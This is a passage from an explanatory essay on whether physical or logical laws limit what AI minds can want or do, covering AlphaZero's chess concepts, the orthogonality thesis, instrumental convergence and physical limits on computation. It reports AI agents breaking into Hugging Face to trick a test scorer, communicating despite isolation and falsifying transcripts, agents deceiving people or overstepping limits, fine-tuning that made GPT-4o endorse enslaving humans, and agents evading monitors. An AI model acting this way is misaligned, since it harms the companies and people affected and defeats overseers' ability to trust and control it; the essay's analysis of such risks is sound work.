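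The choice of test items also affects how similar networks appear. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a representation depends on both the network and its input, so the networks alone are unlikely to explain all the similarity. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that networks could also converge because many researchers try to build human-like systems and designs suited to existing chips tend to succeed, "even if other kinds of intelligence are in fact possible".

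Agreement doesn't even guarantee that two networks represent what we think they do. If every wolf in the training photographs stands in snow, two networks might agree perfectly about pictures of wolves because both have learned to detect snow. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. A network's response correlates with both wolves and snow, so the correlation can't show which one it represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the measures behind the Platonic hypothesis can't solve this problem, so anyone using them risks mistaking a spurious correlation for representation.

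AI systems can be compared with brains, which have a different substrate and history. Huh and colleagues cite earlier work showing that artificial networks share many features with the brain's visual system. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses their hypothesis to predict that larger models, models that learn more tasks, and models that learn from both images and text should resemble brains more closely. Confirming these predictions in language models would be ambiguous evidence, however, because those models learn from text that human brains produced. The choice of similarity score can also affect the result; Gröger and colleagues cite a study in which it changed which models looked most like the brain.

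### Learning to imitate people

If imitation is the main cause, the size of the space of possible minds may matter little for today's AI. Jacob Cannell makes this argument in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), comparing language model training to *distillation*, in which engineers train one network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). The student can come to behave like the teacher even if nobody examines the teacher's internal workings. Cannell argues that because text on the internet is largely a record of human thought, a network that learns to predict it is partly distilling human minds.

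Cannell says this explains why the language models of the time could write poems and code, had trouble multiplying numbers, and were susceptible to flattery, much like people. He concludes that "the width of mindspace is completely irrelevant". Developers who train on human text are aiming near the human circle on Yudkowsky's map of possible minds, rather than picking points at random.

This is a good objection to treating AI development as a random draw, but it doesn't show that the result is a human mind on different hardware. Distillation trains a student model to copy a teacher's outputs, and the student may produce them by a different method. A language model also has to predict text by millions of authors, including fraudsters and fanatics, so it isn't a copy of any one of them. Cannell suggests that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, may have trained on a thousand human lifetimes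 of data.

A model can imitate human values without adopting them as its own goals. One that can explain why cruelty is wrong can usually also write convincing dialogue for a cruel character. Users have also repeatedly found prompts, known as jailbreaks, that make chatbots abandon the behaviour their developers trained into them.

Cannell accepts part of this. He says that distillation does not strongly imply that AI will share our goals, though it does defeat Yudkowsky's argument that AI will be misaligned by default. He still considers AI dangerous, "for we are dangerous". A system that closely resembled people would have some human motives that nobody should want in a very powerful agent.

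His explanation depends on training data, not physical law, so it could stop applying if the data changed. Developers already supplement human text with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving a maths problem or writing a program that passes its tests, even if a person would have done it differently. A model that starts by imitating people may keep many human habits through this stage, but there is less reason to expect it to use human methods as more of its ability comes from trial and error.

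### Chess without human examples

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, is a harder test because it wasn't trained on human games. It started with the rules of chess and a network with random settings, and became stronger than any human by playing against itself. Any human chess concepts in its network therefore can't have come from imitation.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion. They treated a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if a player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took many concepts from Stockfish, a chess program with a scoring formula written by people, and added 116 of their own, including forks, in which one piece attacks two others. They tested each concept as follows:

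1. Show the network up to 100,000 positions from human games and record the 16,384 numbers in one of its layers.
2. Find a weighted sum of a small selection of those numbers that predicts the concept's value.
3. Check the prediction on positions that played no part in step 2.
4. Repeat this for all 20 layers and at many stages of training.

Anyone can work out these concepts from the board, so a correct prediction from the network's layers doesn't by itself show that the network has done any part of the computation. McGrath and colleagues therefore also predicted the concepts from the raw board, and tried to predict random numbers as a check on the method. For many concepts, the network's layers gave better predictions than the board did.

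Early in training, AlphaZero's evaluation of a position depended mainly on material, the value of the pieces each side has left. King safety and mobility, which is how freely the pieces can move, became important only later. Human beginners also tend to count pieces before they notice subtler advantages. A second training run developed the concepts in a very similar way, which suggests that the game itself favours them. But AlphaZero's play developed in notably different ways from human chess over its history.

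The match with human concepts was incomplete. The predictions usually missed part of a concept, and the errors weren't purely random, because positions with large errors had features in common. The method can detect information about a concept, but it can't establish whether AlphaZero uses that information to choose moves. Engineers had also done some of the work Minsky expected a mind to do for itself. They gave the network a separate grid for each type of piece, so it never had to discover that the board contains distinct objects.

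Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked in AlphaZero for concepts that humans lack, which a search for human concepts can't find. They found that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games. They extracted patterns from its network that seemed new to human chess, and kept those they could teach to another network by example. They then gave four of the world's top grandmasters positions illustrating these patterns, along with AlphaZero's moves. All four became better at finding its moves in other positions of the same kind.

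The grandmasters were able to learn these concepts, which were new to them. That is encouraging for people who hope to understand advanced AI, but the earlier test had already removed concepts that couldn't be taught, which made success more likely. Schut and colleagues also searched only for concepts that the network represents as simple linear patterns, and they note that others may take more complicated forms.

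They attribute some of the remaining differences between AlphaZero and human players to their objectives. AlphaZero's training rewards accurate evaluation of the position, whereas a person may also be thinking about the clock or an opponent's nerves. Both still play by the same fixed rules and have the same definition of winning. An AI system that learns from its own experiments in a laboratory or a financial market would not share such rules with us, and its concepts might overlap with ours much less.

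## Whether any law limits what a mind can want

AlphaZero played to win because its engineers rewarded it for winning, and it would have become very good at losing if they had rewarded that instead. If goals are this easy to change at every level of intelligence, limits on what minds are made of or what concepts they use do not protect against dangerous goals.

### One world model, any goal

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

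The main reason to believe the thesis is that a planner needs two kinds of information. Its world model predicts what each action will lead to, and its preferences rank the outcomes. The standard formula in decision theory keeps these apart. The planner picks the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*).

Here P(*s* | *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to outcome *s*, U(*s*) is the value the planner places on that outcome, and Σ means the sum over all outcomes. Someone could replace U without changing P.

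Suppose a planner controls a dam before a storm, and its world model makes these predictions:

| Plan | Electricity generated | Homes flooded |
|---|---|---|
| Release water slowly, starting today | 50 GWh | 0 |
| Hold the water back to sell more power later | 80 GWh | 40 |
| Hold it back, then open every gate at once | 30 GWh | 3,000 |

A planner controlling a dam releases the water slowly if it values keeping homes dry, holds the water back if it values electricity, and waits and then opens every gate if it values floods. It uses the same predictions in each case, and better predictions would help it with any of these goals. For the same reason, the theorems about world models do not determine an agent's goals.

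Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a slightly narrower version of the thesis. He considers it trivially true of a machine with a separate slot for its preferences. But people and neural networks have no such slot, so he offers other arguments. One draws on the variety of human motives, since people have been saints, firefighters, serial killers and conceptual artists. If engineers can build human-level AI, they could presumably build one with any goal a person has had, for instance by uploading that person.

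Armstrong also lists what a critic must believe. If no efficient agent could have some goal *G*, then a society with a million years, vast resources and every incentive to build such an agent would have to fail, as would every possible course of training or evolution. The society couldn't even pursue *G* effectively itself, however much it wanted to. Armstrong finds this incredible, since a big enough threat could motivate people to pursue almost anything. But people under threat would pursue *G* only to escape the threat. Their success would show that intelligence can serve any goal, but not that an intelligent agent could have any goal as its final one.

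A language model's values, or at least the values it expresses, seem much easier to change than its competence. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, extra training on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. Afterwards, when asked questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. The extra training was tiny compared with the training that had given the model its abilities.

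The thesis is only that such agents are possible. Bostrom notes that giving an AI a particular goal might still be hard in practice. Armstrong thinks the thesis is mainly useful to designers as a warning that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. It doesn't predict which goals training will produce. Bostrom guessed in 2012 that an AI that only counted grains of sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That looks less convincing now, because language models learn a great deal about human values from text, and nobody has an obvious way to make one care only about sand.

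### The exceptions its defenders accept

Taken literally, the thesis is false, as Armstrong says himself. He and Bostrom both exclude some combinations of goal and intelligence:

| Excluded combination | Example | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A goal too complex to use | A goal that takes twenty years to check | The agent can't act in time |
| A complex goal in a very simple mind | A thermostat with human values | The mind has nowhere to store the goal |
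| A goal of becoming less intelligent | An urgent desire to be stupid | The agent doesn't stay intelligent for long |
| A goal defined by the agent's own limits | Proving what a more intelligent version of oneself could not prove | The goal changes whenever the agent's intelligence does |

These exceptions rule out hardly any dangerous goals. "Make this company as rich as possible," for example, is short, easy to check and unrelated to the agent's intelligence. A limit on complexity would rule out complicated goals first, and human values are more complicated than most. But human brains hold those values, so they must be simple enough for an intelligent agent to hold.

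Some goals destroy the agent that has them. Over many generations, natural selection would tend to remove creatures that wanted to die. But a suicidal agent can do a lot of harm before it disappears, and an AI system could have such a goal without a long line of ancestors that had survived with it.

### Would intelligent minds agree about morality?

Some philosophers think any sufficiently rational agent would behave morally. Armstrong mentions Alan Gewirth, who argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that an agent contradicts itself if it doesn't. Every agent needs freedom and well-being to act, so Gewirth thought it must claim a right to both. Its only ground for the claim is that it is an agent, so it must grant the same right to all other agents.

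The weak step in the argument is the move from needing something to claiming a right to it. A burglar needs a dark night but doesn't have to believe that anyone owes him one. An AI system could likewise protect its own freedom without thinking that others had a duty to respect it. It would then not be claiming a general right that it also had to grant us.

Bostrom tries not to rest the orthogonality thesis on any theory of morality. The thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate action, because an agent could then learn every moral fact and remain unmoved. But Bostrom argues that the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or might be very good at planning but lack whatever faculty people use to grasp moral truths. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who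 cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never minds pain that will come on a Tuesday. We might call this man irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning, including scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays.

Armstrong adds that great scientists have differed widely in their morals. Darwin was humane, Newton was vindictive, and Shirō Ishii ran Japan's biological weapons programme during the Second World War. These men had similar brains and the same evolved emotions, so their differences are good evidence that human-level intelligence doesn't determine a person's values, but weaker evidence about minds far more intelligent than any human.

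Even if intelligent agents did converge on moral truth, people might not be safe. An agent might become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe before it had worked out what was right. The right action might also be bad for humanity. If morality required creating as much pleasure as possible, for example, a perfectly moral agent might replace humanity with creatures that enjoyed life more.

### Minds that can explain anything

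In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that minds are also alike in what they can understand. He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that any mind can. He draws on the fact that a laptop can run any program a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that minds able to create new explanations similarly differ only in speed and memory. In his view, an AI with this ability would be a person, open to the same kinds of criticism as the rest of us.

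If Deutsch is right, Yampolskiy was wrong to conclude that we could never understand some minds. People could in principle follow an AI system's reasoning and argue with it. But the system might understand their criticism and still not act on it, just as a swindler usually knows why his victims object.

A defender of Deutsch could reply that goals are ideas too, and that a mind unable to question its own goals would lack the creativity that makes it general. This reply works only if criticism can refute a goal as it refutes a theory. Observations can refute a theory about the planets regardless of what anyone wants, but a goal can be faulted only for conflicting with something else the agent values. A misaligned agent may not value anything that conflicts with its goal.

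Bostrom also argues that agents have a reason to protect their final goals. An agent that stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about, which is a loss by the agent's present standards. He allows exceptions, since an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, and people decide to have children knowing that they will come to love them. But in such cases the agent usually changes a goal because doing so serves something it already values.

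Speed and memory also matter. A critic who needs a year to follow an argument can't correct a decision that takes effect tomorrow. In "Beyond Reward and Punishment" (2019), Deutsch answers that the same technology will speed up human thought. It might, but it would have to do so before AI systems got far ahead. On his view AI would be about as safe as people are, and he had granted in a 2012 Aeon essay that a single exceptionally creative person could do enormous harm.

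### A proposed physical law of intelligence

Peter David Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, tries to derive facts about what intelligent systems do from physics. He defines a system's intelligence over some period as

*χ* = *W* / *I*.

*W* is the work the system does, including the later effects of its actions. *I* is the information it processes irreversibly, for example by erasing a memory, measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each). A system scores highly if it does a lot of work while losing little information.

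Fagan's throughput conjecture is that strongly driven systems tend to develop structures that use up gradients faster. A gradient is a difference, such as in temperature or concentration, that can drive a flow. For example, when a thin layer of liquid is slightly warmer at the bottom, heat simply spreads upwards through it. If the temperature difference is large enough, circulating cells form in the liquid and carry the heat faster.

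Some gradients are hard to reach. The energy in a deep coal seam stays there until something can find the coal, dig it up and burn it. Fagan thinks intelligence arises because a system that predicts and plans can reach such gradients. In one passage he calls the rise of intelligence "inevitable", but in his closing discussion he says the conjecture "requires formal, rigorous proof".

He also argues that physics biases intelligent systems towards preserving themselves. Suppose a system does 1,000 units of work while irreversibly processing 100 nats, so that *χ* is 10. If it damages its own memory and has to restore 50 yes-or-no distinctions, it must process at least another 50 × ln 2 nats, or about 35, and *χ* falls to about 7.4. Self-damage therefore lowers the score, but the claim that systems tend to keep it high rests only on the unproved conjecture. Even if they do, that is little reassurance,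 because a system that avoids damage to itself may also resist being switched off.

Fagan's safety proposal has two main parts. The first is to limit how fast a system does work and irreversibly processes information, while leaving it enough spare capacity to repair errors. He presents these limits as conditions under which systems stay stable, not as software that developers could install. The second is "symbiotic" coupling between people and AI, like the partnership between animals and their microbes. He concedes that the harder cases are highly intelligent systems that preserve themselves well. For those systems, safety depends on whether symbiosis limits their influence or that influence becomes concentrated in a single system.

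Fagan's definition of symbiosis uses a second ratio, *κ*, the work a system does divided by the information it preserves. A coupling is symbiotic if it lowers *κ* for neither partner and, over a long enough period, raises it for at least one. But *κ* can rise for bad reasons. A person who does 100 units of work and preserves 50 nats has a *κ* of 2. If an AI overseer made that person forget half of what they knew but do the same work, *κ* would double to 4. Forced labour could raise it too. He says that AI systems should not erode the internal structures of the people who work with them, but the ratio doesn't guarantee this.

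A more general difficulty with deriving safety from physics is that a physical law describes what happens, so it can't by itself tell us what is good for people. Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality pass from what *is* to what *ought to be* without explaining how. A law could still be reassuring if it said that no intelligent system ever kills anyone. But physical laws are about quantities such as energy, charge and entropy, and a wildfire and a hospital both use up energy gradients. Someone would have to show that the behaviour a law favours also keeps people alive and well. The throughput conjecture seems to imply the opposite, since a system that burned all the Earth's fuel as quickly as possible would use up gradients faster than one that left some for us.

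### Means that suit almost any goal

There is better support for a regularity in the means that minds would seek, but this regularity would make AI more dangerous. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Steve Omohundro gave an early version in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), using the example of a chess-playing robot. He argued that, without special precautions, the robot would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would resist being switched off even if it had no fear of death, because it couldn't win at chess while off.

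Bostrom lists five means that help an agent achieve a wide range of goals: survival, keeping the same final goals, greater intelligence, better technology, and more resources. He dislikes the word "drives" because it suggests an urge. Most people have no urge to file a tax return, but they file one to avoid trouble that would get in the way of almost anything else they want.

Even a modest goal may have no natural stopping point. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, there is still a tiny chance that it has miscounted, so it could use more resources to check again and again. It would have a reason to stop only if checking had some drawback for it or if it had something better to do.

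He also mentions several exceptions. Extra resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that has poor technology or whose rivals already control everything within reach. Intelligence isn't always useful either. A young sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021). In a simple case, an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If the four outcomes have different values, each is the best outcome in a quarter of the ways to assign those values, so staying on is best for three-quarters of the possible goals. If staying on gave the agent 99 outcomes to choose from, it would be best for 99% of the possible goals.

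The theorems have strict conditions. The agent must plan perfectly in a finite environment whose rules it knows. The environment must also have a certain symmetry, in which the options open to an agent that keeps its power include a copy of the options it would have without that power. Some of the results also require an agent that cares about the distant future almost as much as the present.

The condition that matters most for AI risk is that "most goals" means most of the ways of shuffling values among outcomes, and developers don't choose goals by shuffling. If they succeed in training a system to shut down on request, it doesn't matter how many other goals would have favoured staying on. Turner himself argued in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target", that rewards shape a network's behaviour without necessarily becoming what it pursues. The theorems show why power is useful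 for so many purposes, but we can't use them to estimate how likely a trained system is to seek it.

Instrumental convergence also makes strange goals more worrying, because an agent that wanted only to compute digits of pi could still compete with us for electricity and land.

### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. Two investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, and that about 700 of them joined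 the attack.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents that broke in seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. An early account, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, said instead that they broke in to steal the test's solutions. Many of the agents had received tasks that an unintended flaw in the test made impossible. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that some agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for shared infrastructure and login details. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

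The agents were apparently pursuing an ordinary goal, passing a test, and to do so they sought information, access and allies, much as instrumental convergence would predict. But they did not always try to preserve themselves. According to Greenblatt, some agents deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that set up the main message board passed its work to a better-resourced successor as its own computing budget ran low. This behavior fits Bostrom's suggestion that software agents, which are easy to copy, may have more reason to preserve their goals than any one copy of themselves.

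The evidence about motives is limited because the investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyze and had to leave much of that work to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They inferred motives largely from the reasoning the agents wrote down, which may not be the full cause of what the agents did. Identifying a motive also doesn't explain where it came from. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to trace such motives back to the way companies train and deploy their systems.

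In a progress report published in June, before the attack, METR (2026) had found a similar pattern. Agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to finish. But METR knew of no agents that had taken drastic action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The July findings support a limited form of instrumental convergence, in which agents seek whatever helps with their current task.

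### Are human-like minds safe?

Whatever limits the laws of nature place on minds, they allow human minds and all the goals that people have had. These limits could guarantee that AI is harmless only if human-like minds would still be harmless once they became faster, more numerous and easy to copy.

History gives little reason to think that any law limits what a mind can want. Dictators have killed millions of people despite thinking at normal speed, sleeping every night, and depending on soldiers and officials who could have refused to obey. An upload of such a person would have fewer of these limits. A million copies running at ten times human speed would do ten million person-years of thinking every year, and at first they would all share the same aims.

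Most people are not dictators, and an upload of a kind, sensible person might be much safer. But people behave well partly because others of roughly equal strength can hold them to account. Copying would also copy any hidden flaw. Bostrom warns that the uploading process, or later enhancements, could corrupt the person's values.

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell grants that AI is dangerous because people are, and describes a slower route to disaster. He expects AI systems to do most of the better-paid intellectual work, while people remain useful for a long time as efficient, general-purpose robots. A power-seeking AI would then have reasons to keep people alive and take control covertly. People might still die in the end because they could no longer afford the technology that kept them alive. Ordinary ambition and patience would be enough for this, without any alien goals. Cannell's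 reasons for expecting people to survive at first depend on how human workers compare with machines, which could change as robots improve.

### Do models come to want the same things?

Even if no law of nature limits goals, similar training might produce similar ones. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for this in "Utility Engineering" (2025). They asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then fitted a value to each outcome. In their statistical model, the chance of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *y* is

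Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²)).

Here *μ* is an outcome's average value, *σ*² measures how much that value varies from one choice to the next, and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If *x* is worth one unit more than *y* on average, and each *σ*² is 0.5, the model chooses *x* about 84% of the time.

More capable models chose more consistently; for example, they were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Their values were also more alike. Disturbingly, some models valued people's lives differently depending on their country, and some placed an AI system's well-being above that of certain people. Mazeika and colleagues suspected that overlapping training data partly caused the similarity. If so, the similarity is better evidence of what developers put into their models than of what minds in general must want.

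It is also unclear how far such answers reveal stable preferences. In "Randomness, Not Representation" (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that leading models' stated preferences were highly unstable when the question format changed. Minor changes in method could reverse what an evaluation seemed to show. Forcing a choice between two outcomes also rules out the answer that they are equally good.

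A choice in a questionnaire has no consequences for the model, so it may not predict what an agent would do in the world. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but joined in anyway. "Utility Engineering" is evidence that models' stated preferences become more alike as the models improve. We know much less about whether their goals also become more alike, and Betley's experiment suggests that a little extra training could make them diverge again.

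### What shared concepts could do for safety

Shared concepts could reduce risk even if they don't produce shared goals, partly by making it easier for people to explain what they want. Armstrong warns that programmers who had to define "keep people safe" from scratch might give a machine exactly the goal they wrote down and only later realise they had wanted something else. A language model already captures some of what people mean by safety. If told to get everyone out of a building quickly, it can infer that nobody wants it to start a fire.

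Developers already use this. In 2022, the AI company Anthropic described a method called constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to principles written in ordinary language. The method would hardly work on a system with no concept of harm.

A shared concept may still fail in unusual cases. Neural networks increasingly agree about which things are similar, but much less about how similar they are. Two systems might agree about every photograph of a happy person but disagree about whether someone is happy when a drug keeps them smiling all day. A powerful system that tried to produce as much happiness as possible might seek out such cases. Shared concepts also make bad aims easier to specify. Training on Betley's flawed code may have changed GPT-4o so broadly because the model already had a general concept of malicious behaviour.

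The other benefit is that people may be able to read a system's reasoning. METR found that the most advanced models relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. Companies' monitoring systems had caught many harmful actions, though the systems varied in quality and agents could disable or fool some of them.

In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues could study the agents' motives because the agents had written out their reasoning. But the agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts examined contained some falsified output. All the falsifications the investigators saw were small, and Greenblatt describes them as easily noticed tests.

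This readability comes from training on human language, and no law guarantees that it will last. Developers could build systems that do most of their reasoning in patterns of numbers, perhaps because that is faster. Such a system might share nearly all our concepts, but people would need other tools to find out what it was planning.

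## How much computation physics allows

No known law stops a mind from having dangerous goals, so physics could limit AI risk only by limiting capability. Physicists have calculated how much a computer could do with a given amount of energy, matter or space, and Scharf and Witkowski list four such limits. The physics behind them is sound, but it's much less clear that any of them is low enough to matter. People who study AI risk have argued at length about how close the human brain comes to one of them.

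### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961, the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer can't erase information without giving off heat. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and the computer resets it to 0 in either case. Before the reset the cell could have been in two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't let the number of possible states of the cell and its surroundings, taken together, go down. The surroundings must therefore gain what the cell has lost, and they do so by absorbing heat. The least amount of heat is

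*E* = *k* × *T* × ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this *Landauer limit* comes to 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit. One joule, roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre, is enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

A colder computer needs less energy per bit. At 3 kelvins, the limit is a hundredth of its room-temperature value. On Earth this saves no energy overall, because even a perfect refrigerator would use the remaining 99% to move the heat back up to room temperature. Running a computer cold would save energy only where the surroundings are already cold, as in deep space.

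The limit applies only to erasing information, not to computing in general. A computer that adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the answer has lost information, because 8 could also have come from 2 and 6. If it keeps the 3 as well, it can work out the 5, so it has erased nothing. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer could do any calculation in this *reversible* way. It would save every intermediate result, copy out the answer, and then run the steps backwards to return its working memory to its original state.

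Reversible computing takes extra memory and extra steps. The machine also has to run slowly to keep other energy losses small, and correcting an error means erasing it. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert, who studies the physics of computing, said that most statistical physicists regard the idea as a "non-starter". A few engineers disagree, and a start-up called Vaire Computing is developing reversible chips. The Landauer limit therefore applies to the kind of computer people build now, but perhaps not to every kind they could build.

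### The most a kilogram could do

Energy also limits the speed of computation. In 1962, Hans Bremermann used quantum mechanics to argue that no computer could process more than *mc*²/*h* bits a second, where *m* is its mass, *c* is the speed of light and *h* is Planck's constant (6.63 × 10^−34 joule-seconds). For one kilogram, this is about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second.

Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved a more exact result in 1998. A physical system with average energy *E*, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least *h*/4*E* seconds to change into a state that can be reliably distinguished from the previous one. Each step of a computation involves such a change, so the system can perform at most 4*E*/*h* steps a second. Seth Lloyd, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied this limit to an imaginary one-kilogram laptop in "Ultimate physical limits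 to computation" (2000). If all the laptop's mass went into computing, *E* would be *mc*², or 9 × 10^16 joules, and the limit would be about 5 × 10^50 operations a second.

For comparison, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith thought that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the human brain. His estimates from the brain's known mechanisms ranged from 10^13 to 10^17. At 10^15 operations a second per brain, Lloyd's laptop could do the work of 5 × 10^35 brains. Nobody could use such a machine, because turning all its mass into free energy would make it as hot as a thermonuclear explosion. But a laptop a billion billion times slower would still have tens of millions of times the computing power of all human brains combined.

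Memory has a ceiling too. Jacob Bekenstein worked out in 1981 that if an object held too much information for its size and energy, someone could drop it into a black hole and make the total entropy of the universe go down, which the second law forbids. The most it can hold, in bits, is

2π*RE* / (*ħc* ln 2),

where *R* is the radius of a sphere that encloses it and *ħ* is *h*/2π. One kilogram in a one-litre sphere, with a radius of 6.2 centimetres, could therefore hold at most 1.6 × 10^42 bits. A human brain has something like 10^14 synapses, the junctions between neurons. If each stores about 5 bits, the estimate that Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* uses, then the brain holds about 5 × 10^14 bits. The ceiling is some 27 orders of magnitude higher (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten).

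### A pile of processors that becomes a black hole

*Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay the physicist Dan Roberts wrote for the investment firm Sequoia Capital, applies this kind of physics directly to AI risk. Roberts argues that people who fear AI tend to ask what is logically possible rather than what is physically possible, and so imagine a machine with unlimited computing power that can do anything. He replies that every AI runs on physical chips, and that enough chips piled together will collapse into a black hole.

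A mass *M* becomes a black hole if it fits inside a sphere of radius 2*GM*/*c*², where *G* is Newton's gravitational constant. Roberts builds his pile from servers that each contain eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. A server weighs 130 kilograms and takes up 0.15 cubic metres, so its density *ρ* is about 867 kilograms per cubic metre, a little less than that of water. Doubling the number of servers doubles the critical radius but increases the radius of the pile by only 26%. However small the first pile, the critical radius eventually catches up. The two are equal when

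*R* = √(3*c*² / (8π*Gρ*)) ≈ 4.3 × 10^11 metres.

If this ball were centred on the Sun, its edge would lie well beyond the orbit of Mars. Its mass would be about 2.9 × 10^38 kilograms, or 146 million Suns, and it would contain about 1.8 × 10^37 GPUs, which Roberts rounds to 10^37. The whole Earth has enough mass for fewer than 4 × 10^23 GPUs.

A real pile would fail much sooner, since even Sandberg's diamond computer could not be much wider than the Earth without collapsing. But the calculation assumes that the servers touch. If we spaced them ten times farther apart in every direction, it would take about 32 times as many to make a black hole. Gravity therefore limits only how many GPUs can sit close together, not the total number.

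Roberts knows that 10^37 GPUs is not a practical number, and he asks whether an AI could do anything with that many that it couldn't do with 10^36. He expects money to run out long before anyone could build either. When he wrote, a computer able to train a leading model cost about $100 million. If the next generation cost $1 billion and each one after that cost ten times more, about five generations would use up the world's entire economic output. A cluster of eight million GPUs would need about 10 gigawatts, not counting cooling, which is as much as New York City uses at its summer peak.

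He thinks physical limits on computing probably don't matter in practice if we think of AI as a technology, even a very transformative one. In his view, they matter only to people who imagine AI as an infinitely powerful god. He sees no clear reason why these limits would hold AI back in science, since people do science without any GPUs. He says he doesn't know whether physics would stop an AI from making artificial life or simulating a person perfectly.

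He also claims that physical constraints "can cut off the very long tail of AI risk". Physics rules out an AI with unlimited computing power, but Carlsmith's six steps to catastrophe don't involve one, so this limit hardly changes the risk.

### How much room is left

A more useful question is how far today's AI is from the limits. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives rough answers in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). It measures progress in *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computing with how well the software uses it. Software that gets the same result with a tenth of the computing raises effective compute by one order of magnitude.

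| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude left | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 12 | A guess at how much better than a brain a learner could be |
| Chip technology | About 6 | The Landauer limit |
| Chip production on Earth | About 5 | Sunlight reaching the Earth |
| Chip production in space | About 9 more | The Sun's total output |

The software figure starts from human learning. A brain doing 10^15 operations a second for 30 years performs about 10^24 operations. Before OpenAI had released a model called GPT-6, Forethought guessed that training one would take 10^29. If each operation is worth the same in both, a person learns about 100,000 times more efficiently than the model, so software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude. Further gains may be possible because people spend little of their lives in focused study, and natural selection, which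 has no foresight, shaped their brains. Forethought uses Davidson and Houlden's estimate that better data and algorithms could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

For chips, Forethought considers an operation that takes two 8-bit numbers and produces one 8-bit answer. This erases 8 bits, or about 10 with intermediate steps. At most 3 × 10^20 bits can be erased per joule, so an ordinary computer could do at most 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. The best chips of early 2025 managed about 10^13, which is about six and a half orders of magnitude below that limit. Only about two of those orders of magnitude look achievable with the present kind of chip. Reversible computing could exceed the limit.

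The estimate for production is based on energy. AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought supposes that this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these give a factor of 300,000, or a little over five orders of magnitude. Collecting all the light the Sun emits would multiply that by about another billion.

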